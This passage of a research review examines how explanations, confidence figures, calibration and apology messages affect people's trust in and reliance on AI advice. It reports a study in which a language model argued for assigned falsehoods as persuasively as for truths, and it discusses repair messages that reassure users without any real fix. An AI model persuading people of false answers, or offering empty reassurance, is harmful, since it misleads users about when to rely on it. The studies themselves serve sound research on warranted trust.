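| Puzzles, explanation by a language model | 3.95 | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles, probability for each option | 4.54 | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT, AI's answer only | Not asked | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT, explanation by a language model | 4.45 | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| LSAT, explanation by an expert | 3.80 | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| LSAT, probability for each option | 4.00 | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

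On the LSAT questions, the language model's explanations helped students accept more right answers and correct more wrong ones, as diagnostic explanations should, and raised their accuracy above the AI's 60%. Cohen and colleagues suggest that verbal explanations suit verbal problems better than they suit visual problems. They also prompted the model differently for the two tasks. For the LSAT, they asked for a short note on every answer option, which may have let students compare the options, whereas for the puzzles they asked only for the logic behind the best choice.

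Trust did not differ significantly between the groups in either experiment, although reliance on the AI did differ for the LSAT questions. Students who saw probabilities for the LSAT options trusted the AI slightly more than those who read expert explanations, but accepted fewer of its correct answers.

The probabilities were also more useful for telling right answers from wrong ones on the puzzles than on the LSAT questions. Cohen and colleagues calculated that accuracy on the puzzles would have risen from 60.5% to 69.5% if students had accepted the AI's answer whenever its probability was more than 10 points above that of the next option, and had otherwise kept their own. The probabilities therefore contained information that the students had not fully used. On the LSAT questions, the model often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers, so students could hardly have used the probabilities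 to find the errors. They did no better when shown the probabilities than when shown the answer alone.

### Additions that persuade without being diagnostic

Explanations had less room to help in the car-price experiment reported in *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026). The 200 participants judged whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000, saw the AI's verdict and could then change their answers. Half also saw which features of the car had influenced the verdict. The researchers had altered some of the input data so that the AI was right only 50% of the time, and they gave participants no feedback. On average, participants changed 1.0 right answers to wrong ones and 0.6 wrong answers to right ones, so seeing the AI's verdicts made their answers slightly less accurate.

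Besides trust, the researchers found a second route to harmful advice-taking, because people who held the AI responsible for the outcome also adopted more false advice. In the researchers' statistical model, the effects of perceived transparency on harmful advice-taking add up as follows:

−0.255 (direct) + 0.211 (through trust) + 0.217 (through responsibility) = 0.173

The harmful routes together outweigh the direct benefit. But these are effects of *feeling* that the AI was transparent, which the researchers could not assign at random. They did randomly assign explanations, which had a correlation of only 0.10 with trust and 0.11 with harmful advice-taking. With 200 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.14 to be distinguishable from zero, so the experiment gives no clear evidence that explanations changed either one. Trust and harmful advice-taking did correlate with each other across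 individuals, at 0.26.

People also respond to cues from an AI that don't indicate whether its advice is right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with an AI that combined an assessment based on photographs with one based on specifications. Some participants saw both assessments as well as the combined advice. The researchers chose the cars so that the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed. Seeing the assessments agree still made people follow the advice more, while seeing them disagree didn't change their decisions.

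The response to agreement is understandable because two independent sources that agree are often more likely to be right. In this system, though, the fraction in Bayes' rule was 1, so agreement did not make an answer more likely to be right. Written explanations also made participants more accurate, again because they followed the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. Such explanations would do harm with an AI that is worse than its user, as would the general reasons for error in the third soldier study.

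A chatbot can also argue for its answer. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, asked people questions about science, logic and probability, then had them discuss five of their answers with a language model that argued for a position the researchers had assigned. In general, the model persuaded people no more often when it argued for the truth than when it argued for a falsehood, so its arguments did not help them tell which was which. The exception was when people had been very confident in their first answer.

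Learning the correct answer after each conversation did help. With this feedback, an assistant that had always been right persuaded people 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. People thus learned which assistant to rely on from its record, and could not tell by judging its arguments themselves.

### Calibrating a confidence figure

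Many AI models give confidence figures that are too high. Developers can correct them so that, for example, it rains on about 80% of the days given an 80% chance. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, tested whether this correction changes what people do. In one experiment, 150 online workers saw rain forecasts and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, 175 people rated how likely they were to approve loans, before and after seeing the predicted chance of repayment. They learned the outcome each time and then rated their trust in the model.

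Calibration reduced the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies from about 9 points to less than 1 for rain, and from about 6 to less than 1 for loans. It had almost no effect on how closely people's decisions followed the stated probabilities.

The researchers also tested a correction based on *prospect theory*, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people weigh risks. In this theory, a stated probability p feels like

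w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

With γ at 0.71, the value the researchers used for Americans, 90% feels like about 79% and 10% like about 17%. To make an 80% chance feel like 80%, the display has to show about 91%. When the researchers applied this correction to the calibrated figures, people's decisions followed the figures significantly more closely than with calibration alone.

The correction changed people's behaviour, but average trust did not differ significantly between the calibrated, uncalibrated and corrected models. Nizri and colleagues suggest that actions may be a better measure of trust than ratings. But the correction also changes how likely rain seems, and someone who thinks rain is more likely has a reason to cancel a picnic even if they trust the forecast no more than before.

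It is also unclear whether people made better decisions. The researchers measured the correlation between the displayed probabilities and people's ratings, and pushing probabilities towards 0% and 100% can raise this correlation even if people respond to each figure as before. The correlation was lower in a comparison group that saw similar probabilities with random outcomes. This shows that people paid attention to the outcomes, but it doesn't rule out an effect from the wider spread of figures. The correction also has a drawback, because a user who keeps count will find that events shown as 91% likely happen only 80% of the time.

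An earlier experiment, *Exploring the effects of human-centered AI explanations on trust and reliance* (2023), also found that explanations changed reliance but not trust. Its 380 participants received price recommendations from an AI. Explanations led them to follow the advice more for some decisions but did not affect their scores on Jian and colleagues' trust questionnaire. Whether the decision was to raise or lower a price mattered more than the explanation.

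However, trust and reliance usually both rise when automation is made more transparent. A meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues, which Short summarises, found that transparency increased trust by 0.81 and reliance by 0.45 and reduced errors by 0.99, on a scale where 0.8 counts as a large effect. Trust rose nearly twice as much as reliance, as Patton and Wickens found when reliability improved. The averages cover very different additions, which according to *Transparent systems, opaque results* include raw data, confidence ratings and descriptions of the algorithm. Raw data may well be better than a description of the algorithm for telling whether an output is right, because users can check the output against the data, while the description is the same for every output.

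People who trust a system more may be less likely to check its output. In a fact-checking experiment, *Show me the evidence* (2026), people who trusted the AI more tended to follow its advice more (a correlation of 0.43) and use the underlying evidence less (−0.29). They were therefore more likely to accept a wrong verdict without looking at evidence that might have shown it was wrong.

### Accounting for an error afterwards

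After a mistake, a system can name the cause, apologise, promise to do better, or combine these responses. Researchers call this *trust repair*. *Maintaining Human-AI Trust* (Kox, 2025), a dissertation on teams of people and AI agents, defines a trust violation as any agent behaviour that reduces a person's trust in the agent. This definition includes errors that correct excessive trust, and restoring that excess would do harm. Kox therefore argues that people should aim for calibrated trust, not maximum trust. One of her examples of overtrust is the backup driver of a self-driving Uber, who was streaming a television show when the car killed a pedestrian.

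*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) gives the wording of several repair messages. After a robot delivered something to the wrong room, its short explanation was that it had mixed up the room numbers. Its longer explanation was that its cameras had been smudged, and that a member of staff had cleaned the lens, so the mistake wouldn't happen again. Another message combined an apology with a promise. The longer explanation includes a cause, a repair and a promise, so if it restores more trust than the short one, researchers can't attribute the difference to the stated cause alone.

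These messages give people different grounds for expecting better service. Suppose the robot has failed on 10 of its last 100 deliveries, six times because of a smudged lens. Neither apologizing nor naming the smudge is a reason to expect more than 90% success next month, although staff who know about the smudge can check the lens before an important delivery. Wiping the lens once will help until it gets dirty again. Only a lasting remedy, such as daily cleaning, would justify an estimate of about 96%.

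According to *When Robots Say No* (2025), research on apologies, denials, promises and explanations after an error has had mixed results, and these strategies did not restore trust to its earlier level. The paper describes an experiment by Bai and Chen in which a robot made mistakes while helping people navigate. Explanations that blamed external factors restored the most trust, and those that blamed a lack of integrity restored the least.

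*WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) cites other experiments suggesting that a robot can regain more trust by apologising and blaming itself for an error than by denying it, and that denial can be worse than no response. These results are compatible with Bai and Chen's because a robot that blames glare from a window still admits the error, whereas one that denies the error contradicts what the user saw.

Weiner's theory of attribution would explain why an external cause helps. *How Terminology Affects Users' Responses to System Failures* applies the theory to machines and notes that people can revise their first judgement of a failure when they learn more about its cause. But a robot that failed beside a window will still fail there after people have forgiven it. An external cause justifies renewed reliance only if it was rare or has gone away, or if the user can recognise it next time.

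Explaining a past error can also help users recognize when the system might fail again. *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* argues that an algorithm's errors usually reflect a lack of competence, not of integrity, so an explanation should clarify the system's limits and the conditions under which it works instead of acknowledging the error in general terms.

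*Who's Sorry Now* (2025) found that chatbot users broadly preferred apologies that explained the mistake, though they disagreed about what kind of apology suited a hallucination, where the chatbot makes something up. This preference is weak evidence that explanations repair trust, because someone may like an explanation and still not rely on the next answer.

Telling people that a system is fallible before it makes an error can limit the loss of trust. In the experiment in *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams*, people initially trusted an agent about equally whether or not it gave a measure of uncertainty with its advice. After the agent made an error, trust fell less among those who had seen the uncertainty measure. Whether the agent apologised also affected how trust changed afterwards.

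### Whether the restored trust was warranted

An error can greatly reduce trust without reducing reliance much. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), average trust in a delivery robot rose from 65.3 to 76.5 after a success and fell to 57.0 after a failure. Yet 90% of participants were willing to let the robot try again after one failure, and 63% after two. Repairing trust after a first error may therefore do little to increase reliance.

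The researchers scripted the robot's failure and measured trust again after an apology and after a short reflection period. Any trust that returned was a response to the apology, because the robot had not yet done anything better. Ratings like these can show that a message restores trust, but not that the trust is warranted. To test that, researchers would need to randomise both the message and whether the robot improves, then measure trust and reliance over many further tasks. If a promise increased reliance equally on robots that improved and robots that did not, it would, like an excuse, reassure people without helping them tell which robots had improved.

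Research on repeated errors suggests that people do eventually check. *WSM-Aware HRI* cites research in which apologies, explanations and promises stopped restoring trust as errors accumulated, and in which trust fell more sharply after a robot broke a promise than after simpler attempts at repair. But users have to notice the errors first. The people who talked to a consistently wrong chatbot without feedback still believed it about half the time.

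A repair message, like a warning, is informative only if its likelihood depends on whether the fault was fixed. Suppose engineers fix half of all faults. If the robot promises improvement after every fault, the chance that it was repaired is still 50% after a user hears the promise. If it makes the promise only after passing a test that all repaired robots and a tenth of unrepaired ones pass, the chance rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 91%.
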